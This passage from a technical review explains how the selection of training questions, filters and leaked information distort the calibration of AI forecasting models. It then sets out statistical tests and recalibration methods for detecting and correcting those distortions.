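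The choice of forecast date can also reveal the answer. Turtel and colleagues picked the date at random between a question's opening and its scheduled close. If the event happens in March and the close is in December, the date can fall after the event, when the news already contains the answer. *Do Your Own Research* instead set the date 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. This avoids that problem, but the date itself may give the answer away if the dataset includes questions that resolved early. A model asked on March 1 about a December deadline could infer that the question resolved by the end of May, and so that the event probably happened.

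### Different base rates

The share of questions that resolve yes varies widely between sets. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write questions about current events and resolved them a few months later. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected questions from Kalshi. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports the share that resolved yes in a Metaculus contest.

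| Questions | Source | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,531 from Kalshi | Nel | 42.3% |
| Metaculus yes-or-no questions | Bosse and colleagues | About 30% |
| 1,499 written by AI agents | Bosse and colleagues | 29.1% |
| Metaculus contest for AI systems, early 2025 | Thinking Machines | 18.8% |
| ForecastBench questions from markets and forecasting sites | *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | About 12% |

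These rates depend on how the questions are sampled as well as on the platform. If a developer keeps every contract on a nomination race with 20 candidates, the race adds one yes and 19 no answers. The rates also vary by subject. In a sample of 300 of Nel's questions, 60% of company questions resolved yes, compared with 35% of sports questions and 21% of election questions.

If the only difference between two sets is their base rate, a simple correction converts forecasts from one to the other:

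corrected odds = forecast odds × (base-rate odds in use) / (base-rate odds in training)

Suppose 27% of the training questions resolve yes (odds of 0.37), while 40% of the questions the forecaster is used on do (odds of 0.67). The correction multiplies the odds of each forecast by the ratio of the two, 1.8. A forecast of 10% has odds of 0.111, which rise to 0.2, or a probability of 16.7%. A forecast of 50% becomes 64%, and one of 90% becomes 94%. With Bosse and colleagues' 29.1% as the training rate, the 10% forecast would become 15.3%.

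On the log-odds scale, the correction adds 0.59 to every forecast, so the error is in the intercept and the calibration slope stays at 1. The error can also run in the other direction. A forecaster trained where 40% of questions resolve yes and used where 12% do would forecast 10% when the true chance is about 2%, and 90% when it is 65%. Its forecasts are too high for favorites as well as longshots, which distinguishes this error from the favorite-longshot bias, though someone who looked only at unlikely events might confuse the two.

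The correction works because a forecast's odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence about the particular event. Dividing by the old base-rate odds leaves the evidence, which can then be multiplied by the new base-rate odds. This assumes that the forecaster was calibrated on its training questions, and that events that happen look the same in both sets of questions, as do events that don't, so that a piece of evidence changes the odds by the same factor in each.

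The second assumption fails when the base rate changes only because the mix of subjects changes. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 20% for a typical election question and 60% for a typical company question. If three-quarters of the training questions are about elections, the base rate in training is 30%. If users ask about each subject equally often, the base rate for their questions is 40%, but the model's forecasts are still right. The correction would wrongly raise them from 20% to 28% and from 60% to 70%.

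Base rates also affect how good a forecaster looks. In Mantic's test contest, always forecasting 50% would score 0 and perfect foresight would score 100. Always forecasting 18.8%, the base rate from the previous contest, would score 22.3, about half the 45.8 that Mantic's trained model scored. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions in nine subjects. A model's score varied more across subjects than scores varied across the four Claude models, so a change in the mix of questions could be mistaken for a change in the model's skill.

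### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets supply too few questions for large-scale training, so many developers have language models write more from news articles. If the articles appeared after the events, the questions will favor things that happened, because newspapers seldom report on things that didn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes one such question, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes.

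The paper measures how much such clues reveal by using a small language model from 2021, trained to guess answers from the wording alone. The model was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from one news-generated dataset, compared with 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on questions from the forecasting site Manifold. Random guessing would have been right half the time. A forecaster that learned this shortcut would overestimate the chances of oddly specific events, most of which are very unlikely. This would resemble the overpricing of longshots, but the cause would be the training questions rather than bettors.

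Other events are missing from the news. If a company shuts down early in the year, few later articles will mention it, so a question writer is unlikely to ask about its autumn revenue. That question would have been reasonable before the shutdown, and the answer would have been zero.

Writing the questions before the events avoids most of these problems. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated each question using only news from before a cutoff and had a separate model look up the answer in later reports. They discarded questions the model could not resolve with high confidence. That step may bring back some of the bias, because there is often no report when an event fails to happen. If 30 of 100 events happen, and the model confirms all 30 but only 50 of the 70 that don't, the base rate among the remaining questions rises from 30% to 37.5%.

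Wrong answers cause a different error. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved automatically. Two had been resolved yes instead of no or the reverse, and two more should have been canceled. If 2% of all answers were reversed at random, events with a 1% chance would appear to happen about 3% of the time, and events with a 99% chance about 97% of the time. A model trained on those answers would give forecasts that are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, as in the favorite-longshot bias. These forecasts would still look calibrated in any test with the same rate of reversed answers.

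### An open-ended alternative

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained its model mostly on open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones. The model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state the probability that it was right. Such questions can't teach a model to favor yes, and the model is much less likely to guess the answer by luck.

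The process started with 248,321 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another checked and edited them. The table shows how many questions were left after each step.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write questions from the articles | 744,963 |
| Remove invalid questions, such as those the article does not clearly answer | 295,274 |
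| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Keep only suitable types of answer, such as names and places | 62,279 |
| Keep only questions that resolved after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, but it improved when the researchers removed the giveaways before training it on 30,000 questions. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied produced better results than training on those 30,000.

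Late reporting was harder to fix. An article may describe an event that happened weeks or months earlier, so if a question is based on the article's date, other articles may have already reported the answer. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known. Doing the same for the training questions would have cost too much, so some of those were probably too easy.

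The questions also imply that an event will happen. For example, a question might ask who will become prime minister by a certain date, with the answer taken from an article about the appointment. A model trained on such questions gets little practice in judging whether the event will happen at all.

Training improved calibration on the researchers' own test questions and on three tests unrelated to the news: SimpleQA, which covers facts, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which require reasoning in academic subjects. This is good evidence that the model became better at recognizing when it might be wrong. It is weaker evidence about how well the model forecasts rare events, because the test answers are already fixed and the model is uncertain only about its own knowledge.

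In a smaller comparison, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but training on a mixture of the two types did. The final training set therefore included 2,000 Metaculus questions. Training made the final model's forecasts more consistent in most respects, but the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite conflicted more than before.

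### Many contracts on one event

Training treats each contract on an election as a separate example, even though one result settles them all. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation r, the outcomes carry about as much information for estimating an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 contracts are worth about two independent questions, but they influence the model 50 times as much as a single question does.

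The choice of resolved questions can teach a model to be overconfident. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a series has a two-thirds chance (heads) or a one-third chance (tails). Someone who doesn't know the result should forecast 50% for each event, which gives an average log score of −0.69. Always forecasting 67% scores −0.64 after heads and −0.87 after tails, so it does worse on average but better half the time.

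According to the paper, reckless forecasters win contests. Training has the same weakness if all the questions come from the months after one election. The model sees only one election result, and the reward favors forecasts that treated that result as certain. Adding questions from other election years would help, unlike adding more from the same months.

Learning one answer can also reveal another. A model that has learned who won an election can more easily infer who won the primaries. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once and in date order, because repeating questions taught the model what had happened. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a model trained in date order has already learned about events shortly before each question, so it gets practice only at short horizons. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date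 order and random order, so the problem may be small for some datasets.

Developers handle groups of related contracts in several ways. Dai and colleagues kept one contract at random from each Kalshi event, and Nel kept at most two questions from each recurring series. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excluded all contracts from groups in which only one could win, on the grounds that they distort tests of calibration. But these groups contain many of the longshots, so excluding them removes much of the evidence about unlikely events. Developers could instead keep every contract and divide one question's weight among all those on the same event. The choice matters because a similar change in weighting turned longshot buyers' average loss on Polymarket into a gain.

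### Filters on price and trading

Developers often remove questions that look too easy. *Do Your Own Research* hid market prices from the model and kept only questions priced between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. The model therefore never trained on the contracts where the favorite-longshot bias costs bettors the most.

The filter could also make forecasts too cautious. For example, the published evidence might justify a forecast of 95% on each of 100 questions. In 80 of them the market price is above 90%, and 78 of those events happen. In the other 20 the price is lower, perhaps because traders know about an obstacle, and 17 happen. The filter removes the first group, so the model learns to forecast 85% from such evidence and would be underconfident on a full set of questions. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, but the test questions had passed the same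 filter, so the result does not show whether training made the model underconfident on unfiltered questions.

A minimum trading volume can introduce a different bias, because total volume includes trades made after the forecast date. *Do Your Own Research* required at least $5,000, and the study that left out grouped contracts required $50,000. An unlikely event that happens or nearly happens may attract far more trading than one that people forget, so the filter may keep too many of the longshots that won. Counting only trades from before the forecast date would avoid this.

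### Information from after the forecast date

Leaked information can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Suppose a model finds articles that strongly suggest an event will happen. When all the articles are from before the forecast date, such events happen 80% of the time. But in a third of the training questions, one of the articles was updated after the event happened, so the outcome of those questions is always yes. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, it will learn to forecast 87%. In live use, with no updated articles, the events will happen only 80% of the time. A test on past questions with the same leaks would still show perfect calibration.

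Search engines are a common source of leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows a search limited to before October 2024 that returned a page with a January publication date about October's Nobel Peace Prize. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic returned prominent results about the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field would have looked for then.

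The model may also already know how a question resolved. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date, but a model may know about later events. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff. When the researchers told it that the date was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on November 15, though it may have guessed this from earlier reports that the two planned to meet. It is safer to use only events from after a model's release.

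Filters reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used four layers of protection, and a later check found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks were independent, a model that read 20 results would see at least one leak in about 26% of its forecasts, though not every leak reveals the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the resulting bias as the average amount by which a test on past events understates the error a model would make without leaks.

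Strict filters can cause the opposite problem. Chandak and colleagues gave their model no articles from the month before a question resolved. In one example from *Do Your Own Research*, the filter rejected pages the model tried to read, and the model's search for recent news about a June 2026 question returned an article from August 2024. A model trained on poor evidence learns to be cautious. It may then be underconfident in live use, when it has up-to-date news, unless its training also included questions with fuller evidence.

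### Selection in betting data

Racetrack data mostly avoid these problems. Every race ends the same day, each horse either wins or loses, and the records include the losers. Snowberg and Wolfers could therefore study every start in the United States over ten years without deciding which questions to keep.

Prediction markets resemble a training set because people select the questions. An exchange lists contracts that it expects people to trade, so we can learn little from its prices about events that nobody finds interesting. Researchers then apply their own filters, such as Bürgi and colleagues' minimum trading volume and Le's price limits. The results can also depend on which contracts have resolved. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, leaving out recent contracts turned the average loss per longshot contract into a gain. Contracts that resolved yes early cannot explain this change,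 because removing them would have made longshots look worse.

The choice of resolved questions changes the forecasts of an AI trained on them, whereas in a study of betting it affects only the estimate of the bias, not the prices bettors paid.

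## How to detect distortions in a trained forecaster

Training can make forecasts compressed, overconfident or biased toward "yes", and each fault needs a different correction. Developers can look for these faults by comparing forecasts with outcomes, market prices or one another. Outcomes are the best evidence, as long as the test questions were not used in training and contain no leaked information.

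### Calibration slopes by subject and horizon

The calibration slope is above 1 for compressed forecasts and below 1 for overconfident ones, but a single slope for all questions can hide large errors. Suppose a model forecasts 70% for 1,000 political events, of which 800 happen, and 70% for 1,000 weather events, of which 600 happen. Overall, 1,400 of the 2,000 events happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its political forecasts are ten percentage points too low and its weather forecasts ten points too high.

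On Kalshi, Le found slopes ranging from 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour to 1.83 for political contracts two days to a month before closing. A model that copied those prices would make opposite errors on the two groups, and these could cancel out in a single slope fitted to all its forecasts. Developers should therefore fit a separate slope for each subject and horizon.

Estimating a separate calibration slope for each group of forecasts takes many questions. Suppose half the forecasts in a group are 20% and half are 80%. An 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.3, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 300 independent questions. Six subjects and four horizons make 24 groups, which together require about 7,200 questions. Even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, about one of the 24 slopes would look significantly wrong by chance.

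With less data, developers can combine each group's slope with the average for all groups. For example, suppose slopes vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of 1.1. Fifty questions on a new subject give a slope of 1.7, with a standard error of 0.25. Weighting 1.1 and 1.7 by their precision gives an estimate of about 1.45. Le also used a hierarchical model, which applies the same principle to all the groups at once.

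### Regressing the error on the forecast

Bürgi and colleagues tested Kalshi's prices with a regression that the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969. It works equally well for an AI forecaster:

y − p = α + ψp + ε

Here y is the outcome, p is the forecast and ε is the part of the error that the line doesn't explain. If the forecasts are calibrated, both α and ψ are zero. Compressed forecasts give a negative α and a positive ψ. With a calibration slope of 1.3, for example, events forecast at 10% happen 5.4% of the time and events forecast at 90% happen 94.6% of the time. A line through those two points has an α of −0.058 and a ψ of 0.115.

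The test should cover both coefficients together. Testing only ψ would have missed the miscalibration in Kalshi's political contracts, where ψ was 0.022 with a standard error of 0.021, which could easily be chance. But α was −1.9 cents, and the joint test decisively rejected calibration. At 50 cents, the fitted line implies that "yes" buyers lost an average of 0.8 cents.

The regression measures errors in percentage points, so a serious error at 2% barely affects it. The calibration slope gives such errors more weight because it uses log-odds, which magnify differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%. But the regression is easy to extend. Nothing known on the forecast date should predict the error, so a developer can add a variable for whether the event would be good news, how the question is worded or where the question came from. If the model overestimates the chances of good news,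 the coefficient on the good-news variable would be negative, even if the forecasts were calibrated overall.

Both regressions need standard errors that allow for related questions. Bürgi and colleagues had an average of 3.5 daily prices for each "yes" contract, and if a contract won, its error was positive on every day. Errors on rival contracts tend to have opposite signs, because when one contract wins, the others lose. Bürgi and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by event and by contract, treating related errors as a group when estimating how much the results could vary by chance. They also left out the "no" contracts, which mirror the "yes" contracts and would have doubled the apparent sample without adding information.

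A developer who collects ten daily forecasts on each of 100 questions has 1,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. If one election settles many of the questions, there may be fewer than 100 independent outcomes, and the developer should treat all the questions it settles as one cluster.

### Small probabilities need many questions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to events whose true chance is 3%. Among 800 such events, about 24 will happen instead of the 40 forecast. A sample of roughly that many events gives an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level. The table gives the number needed for other forecasts. In every row, someone who paid a price equal to the forecast would lose 40% of the stake on average.

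| Forecast | True chance | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 47 |
| 10% | 6% | 390 |
| 5% | 3% | 810 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4,200 |

Few test sets are this large. Turtel and colleagues used 1,265 Polymarket questions in their 2025 experiment, and one of their trained models put 13.1% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, or only about 166 in total.

A developer can get more data by treating a 95% forecast as a 5% forecast of the opposite outcome. This is safe only if the model doesn't lean toward "yes" or "no". A lean toward "yes" makes forecasts too high at both ends of the scale, so reversing the high forecasts makes the two errors cancel and hides the lean.

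Expected calibration error, the usual summary, can hide errors in the tails. If 50 of 1,000 forecasts are 5% and the true chance in those cases is 3%, this adds only 0.001 to the total. Errors within one bin can also cancel. Suppose the bin from 0 to 10% contains equal numbers of 1% and 9% forecasts, and the events happen 3% and 7% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 5%, so the measured error is zero, even though the events given a 1% chance happen three times as often as predicted.

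Chance makes even good forecasters look miscalibrated. Turtel and colleagues used ten bins of about 127 forecasts each. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated forecaster as accurate as the market would have a measured calibration error of about 0.025. The market's was 0.043, so much of it may be noise.

Narrower bins can make the measured calibration error unstable. Imagine a forecaster that gives 49.9% before every "no" and 50.1% before every "yes". In one wide bin the forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but grouping them by their exact value gives an error of 49.9 points. Rounding every forecast to 50% would remove that error. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) discusses this instability, which affects any measure that groups forecasts by their exact value.

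For rare events, comparing the expected number of events with the actual number is more informative. If a model assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and 2% to each of another 200, the expected number is seven. If 15 happen, the forecasts are almost certainly too low, since accurate forecasts would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time.

### Betting against the market

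Market prices can also be used to test whether trading on the forecasts would make money. Turtel and colleagues simulated a trader who bought one share on each of their 1,265 test questions. The trader bought "yes" if the model's forecast was above the Polymarket price and "no" if it was below, and paid one cent more than the quoted price to cover costs.

The ReMax model, which combined seven answers, made $52 on bets costing $433, a return of 12%. The model trained using GRPO without the division made $54 on $428, and OpenAI's o1 made $39. Even the model Turtel and colleagues started with made a profit before they trained it.

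All four models were less accurate than the market, but they could still make money because each bet depended only on whether the forecast was above or below the price. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the model forecasts 95%. The price is much closer to the true chance, but buying "yes" at 51 cents still earns an average of 9 cents.

The profit is unlikely to be due to luck. Its standard deviation would be about $14 if the questions were independent, but larger if they were related.

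A model's trading profit could come from the market's errors instead of the model's forecasting skill. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's traders bet too much on "yes". In a market like that, a model that gave every event a low probability would keep buying "no" and make money without using any information about the events. Compressed prices create a similar opportunity. With Le's slope of 1.83, a political contract priced at 70 cents pays out about 83% of the time, so a program that bought all such contracts at 71 cents would earn an average of 12 cents on each.

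The usual favorite-longshot bias probably doesn't explain Turtel and colleagues' result. The shares their ReMax model bought cost an average of 34 cents, which suggests that it mostly bet on the less likely side, where the bias loses money. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied and returned about 20%. When prices strongly favored one side, the model did no better than chance.

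But Polymarket's prices can also be biased in the middle of the range. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that contracts priced around 60 cents paid out 7.3 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Some quoted prices may have been out of date, and a real trader might have had to pay more than one extra cent.

Betting can't reveal an error that the model shares with the market. A model that copied every price would place no bets, however biased the prices were.

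### A control that uses only the price

To separate knowledge from market bias, a developer could run the same simulation with a control that only recalibrates prices. The control would fit a calibration line to earlier prices and outcomes for each subject and horizon, then apply it to each new price. This would correct the market's usual errors without using any information about the event beyond its price, subject and horizon. The model's results would be good evidence of knowledge only if it earned more than the control.

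Suppose 100 contracts are priced at 60 cents each and 67 of them pay out. The control buys "yes" on all 100 at 61 cents and makes $6. A model that buys "yes" on a random half and "no" on the rest loses about $1. A better model also splits its bets evenly, but wins 40 of its 50 "yes" bets and 23 of its 50 "no" bets. It makes $12, but anyone who knew that 60-cent contracts were too cheap could have made half of that.

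Qiu and Qiu in effect ran such a control. Their rule for buying "no" on expensive temperature contracts used only the price and the time left before the day's peak, yet it returned 51% after fees. A weather model that was simply less confident than the market would have made many of the same bets. Their rule for cheap contracts won 97.8% of its 11,924 bets but lost 0.2% of the money staked, so the share of winning bets is a poor measure of success.

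A regression can make the same comparison without simulated money:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(price) + c · logit(forecast)

If c is zero, the forecast adds nothing to the recalibrated price. Unlike one-share bets, this version also uses the size of each disagreement.

The developer could also estimate how much of the market's bias the model has inherited by regressing the model's error, y − p, on the recalibrated price minus the actual price. The coefficient should be about 1 if the model has inherited all of the bias and about 0 if it has inherited none.

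For a contract at 70 cents, Le's slopes imply that d can be as high as +13 points in politics and as low as −6 in weather. A model that forecasts 70% for both has all of the market's bias, while one that forecasts 76.5% and 67% has half. A high coefficient doesn't prove that the model learned the bias from prices, because traders and models may make the same mistake independently. Retraining the model without prices would help show whether it did.

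### Adding and multiplying forecasts

Some errors show up before any question resolves. Suppose ten candidates each have a 10% chance of winning an election. A forecaster that compresses log-odds by a factor of 1.3 gives each candidate 15.6%, so its ten forecasts add up to 156%, although only one candidate can win. A forecaster with a calibration slope of 0.8 is overconfident and would give each candidate 6%, for a total of 60%. The developer has to ask about each candidate in a separate run, since a model that sees all ten questions can make its answers add up to 100%.

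A total above 100% could also mean that the model leans toward "yes". Asking separately about an event and its opposite helps to distinguish this lean from compression. Compression changes chances of 70% and 30% to 66% and 34%, which still add up to 100%. A lean toward "yes" strong enough to raise 10% to 15.6% would raise two 50% chances to about 62% each, for a total of about 125%. A developer who tested only pairs of opposites would therefore miss compression.

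Compound events provide another check, similar to the exactas that Snowberg and Wolfers used to study bettors. The chance that A and B both happen must equal the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing the lower house and, if it does, a 12.5% chance of passing the upper house, so the true chance that it passes both is 2.5%. A forecaster that divides the log-odds of each answer by 1.3 gives 25.6% and 18.3% for the two steps, which multiply to 4.7%, but it gives 5.6% when asked directly about both.

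That mismatch exposes the compression. But if the model answers the direct question by multiplying its two estimates, it gives 4.7%, which passes the check even though it is nearly twice the true chance.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested forecasters built from eight language models with ten checks of this kind. It scored each conflict by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The score is higher for conflicts near the extremes. Giving 50% and 60% to an event and its opposite scores 0.010, while giving them 89% and 1% scores 0.057, even though both pairs miss 100% by ten points.

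The multiplication check was one of the best guides to accuracy. The size of forecasters' violations of it correlated with their Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on pairs of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The models date from 2024, and part of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

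Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them better. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove conflicts, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues had more success with a second model that reconciled forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. A forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can also pass some checks. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the check on opposites, though it fails the multiplication check, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

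### Lower bounds on calibration error

Conflicting answers don't always mean that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a model always correctly answers 0% or 100% when asked whether it will happen, but always answers 50% when asked whether it will fail to happen. Both sets of answers are calibrated, yet every pair adds up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. Kato uses this example to show that the average size of the conflicts can overstate the calibration error.

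The average forecast can still show that some error exists. In elections with ten candidates and one winner, 10% of candidates win. If the forecasts average 15.6%, the average calibration error is at least 5.6 points, whoever wins.

Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate and works out the largest one that a set of answers supports. The method uses a hypothetical bettor who trades against the model's answers. The bettor chooses each stake using only the answer to that question, and every group of bets ends in the logically possible outcome that is worst for the bettor. If the bettor still makes money on average, the answers cannot be calibrated, and the average profit is a lower bound on the error. Because small changes in the answers can make the best bound jump, Kato also limits how sharply the stakes can vary with the answers. This can lower the bound but makes it stable.

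In October 2026 Kato reported results for four models that sorted texts into categories. Each model answered related questions, such as whether a text belonged to a category and whether it did not. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset qualified for the full test, and all seven produced certificates of between 2.9 and 19.4 percentage points. Each certificate became positive after between 170 and 1,580 texts. The certificates were about half to nine-tenths as large as the calibration errors that Kato estimated from the correct answers.

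These models were not forecasting events, and Kato left out conditional questions such as the chance of B if A happens. The statistical guarantee also assumes independent texts, but many forecasting questions depend on the same event. A certificate also can't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives an average of 80% both to a set of events and to their opposites, the two errors must add up to at least 60 points, but either set of answers could be right. A certificate of zero means only that the test found no proof of miscalibration.

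### Predictable updates

Repeated forecasts on the same question allow another test. A forecaster that expects to raise its forecast tomorrow should raise it today, so future changes should average zero whatever the current forecast is. Compressed forecasts break this rule if they become more accurate as the event approaches. Forecasts of 70% will then tend to rise and forecasts of 30% to fall.

A regression of the change on the earlier forecast measures this drift:

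change = β₀ + β₁ · earlier forecast

A positive β₁ means high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones. A negative β₁ means forecasts tend to move back toward the middle, as they would after an overreaction.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses β₁ to study how models' opinions change as they reason. β₁ was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a model reasoned step by step, including all 18 that involved forecasting. The average for forecasting was 0.037, which means that the gap between a question that starts at 10% and one that starts at 90% grows by about three points with each step. The paper interprets this as models reasoning in favor of their initial opinions, and setups with a larger β₁ tended to have worse Brier scores.

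This is weaker evidence about how models respond to news. The models received no new evidence as they reasoned, and a second model estimated their opinions from the written text. A positive β₁ could also mean that the first opinion was too cautious and further reasoning corrected it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) examines responses to news more directly by comparing models' revisions with those of human forecasters. This comparison measures agreement with people, but people also misjudge news.

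The size of the changes provides a second test. If a forecaster updates correctly, its squared changes on a question should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. A question that starts at 25% has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, which falls to zero when the question resolves. The sum of the squared changes should therefore average 0.1875 over many such questions. A forecast that moves up or down by ten points every day exceeds this total after 19 days, which suggests overreaction if such movement is typical of the forecaster.

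*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) applied this test to more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange. Prices moved too much early on, when most news was weak, and too little near the end, when news was strong. In a laboratory experiment, people likewise overreacted to evidence that should have moved them from 50% to less than 60%, and underreacted to evidence that should have moved them to 67% or more. Early and late errors can cancel out, so this test also needs separate results for each horizon.

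Random variation in a model's answers can look like overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both tests to AI agents and warns that the tests can wrongly classify a rational agent as overreacting. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the noise adds an average of 0.005 to the squared changes with every update. Over 30 updates that comes to 0.15, almost as much as the total expected for a question that starts at 25%. Developers can estimate the noise by asking the same question several times with the same information, and subtract its contribution from the total.

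A large reversal can be justified. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that gave a 98% chance that a stock would reach $188, because it had found a daily high above that level. The agent lowered its forecast to 45% after it learned that only prices after the market's creation counted and found a market price that favored "no". Hundreds of records like this can show whether an agent generally reacts too much, but a single record is not enough.

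A forecaster can pass all the logical checks and still be wrong. A model that gives one candidate 60% and the only rival 40% is coherent even if the true chances are reversed. If developers train a model to pass the checks, passing them becomes even weaker evidence of accuracy. Testing whether coherent forecasts are calibrated requires comparing them with outcomes.

### What recalibration can repair

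Recalibration replaces each forecast with the frequency that past outcomes suggest. It can correct compression, overconfidence and a general lean toward "yes" or "no", as long as the error depends only on the stated probability. Events with the same forecast all get the same correction, so in the earlier example of political and weather events that all got 70%, a correction that ignored the subject would leave both errors in place.

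Recalibration is also risky in the tails, where there is little data. A slope of 1.3 turns a 2% forecast into 0.6%. If the developer estimated the slope mostly from forecasts between 20% and 80%, hardly any evidence supports such a large cut. It is safer to limit the correction to the range the data cover.

Making forecasts logically consistent without using outcome data is a more limited repair. Suppose a model correctly gives an event an 80% chance but gives its opposite 60%, when the opposite's true chance is 20%. The closest consistent pair is 60% and 40%. The expected combined Brier score improves, but the forecast that was right is now 20 points too low. Kato shows that this kind of adjustment never worsens the combined Brier score but can increase calibration error.

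Developers should test any correction on questions that come after the ones used to fit it, as Qiu and Qiu did with the curve they fitted to temperature prices. A random split would have put events from the same days in both the fitting and the test data, which could have made the correction look better than it was.

New subjects are the hardest case. Suppose political questions give a slope of 1.5, and the developer applies it to weather questions whose true slope is 0.8. The correction raises an 80% weather forecast to 89%, when it should lower it to 75%. The error grows from 5 points to 14. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem with new sources of questions. A correction fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket made a model's calibration worse on Kalshi.

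If a subject has no resolved questions, the best estimate of its slope is the average slope for other subjects. In the earlier example, that average was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the new subject's slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7. A large correction in either direction would be hard to justify.

A developer can look for early signs of distortion by adding up the probabilities a model gives to rival outcomes. If the model gives ten rivals 15.6% each, a correction with a slope of 1.3 lowers the total from 156% to 100%, which is at least consistent with compression. If the model already gives them 10% each, the same correction lowers the total to 54%, so the developer should not apply it to those questions.
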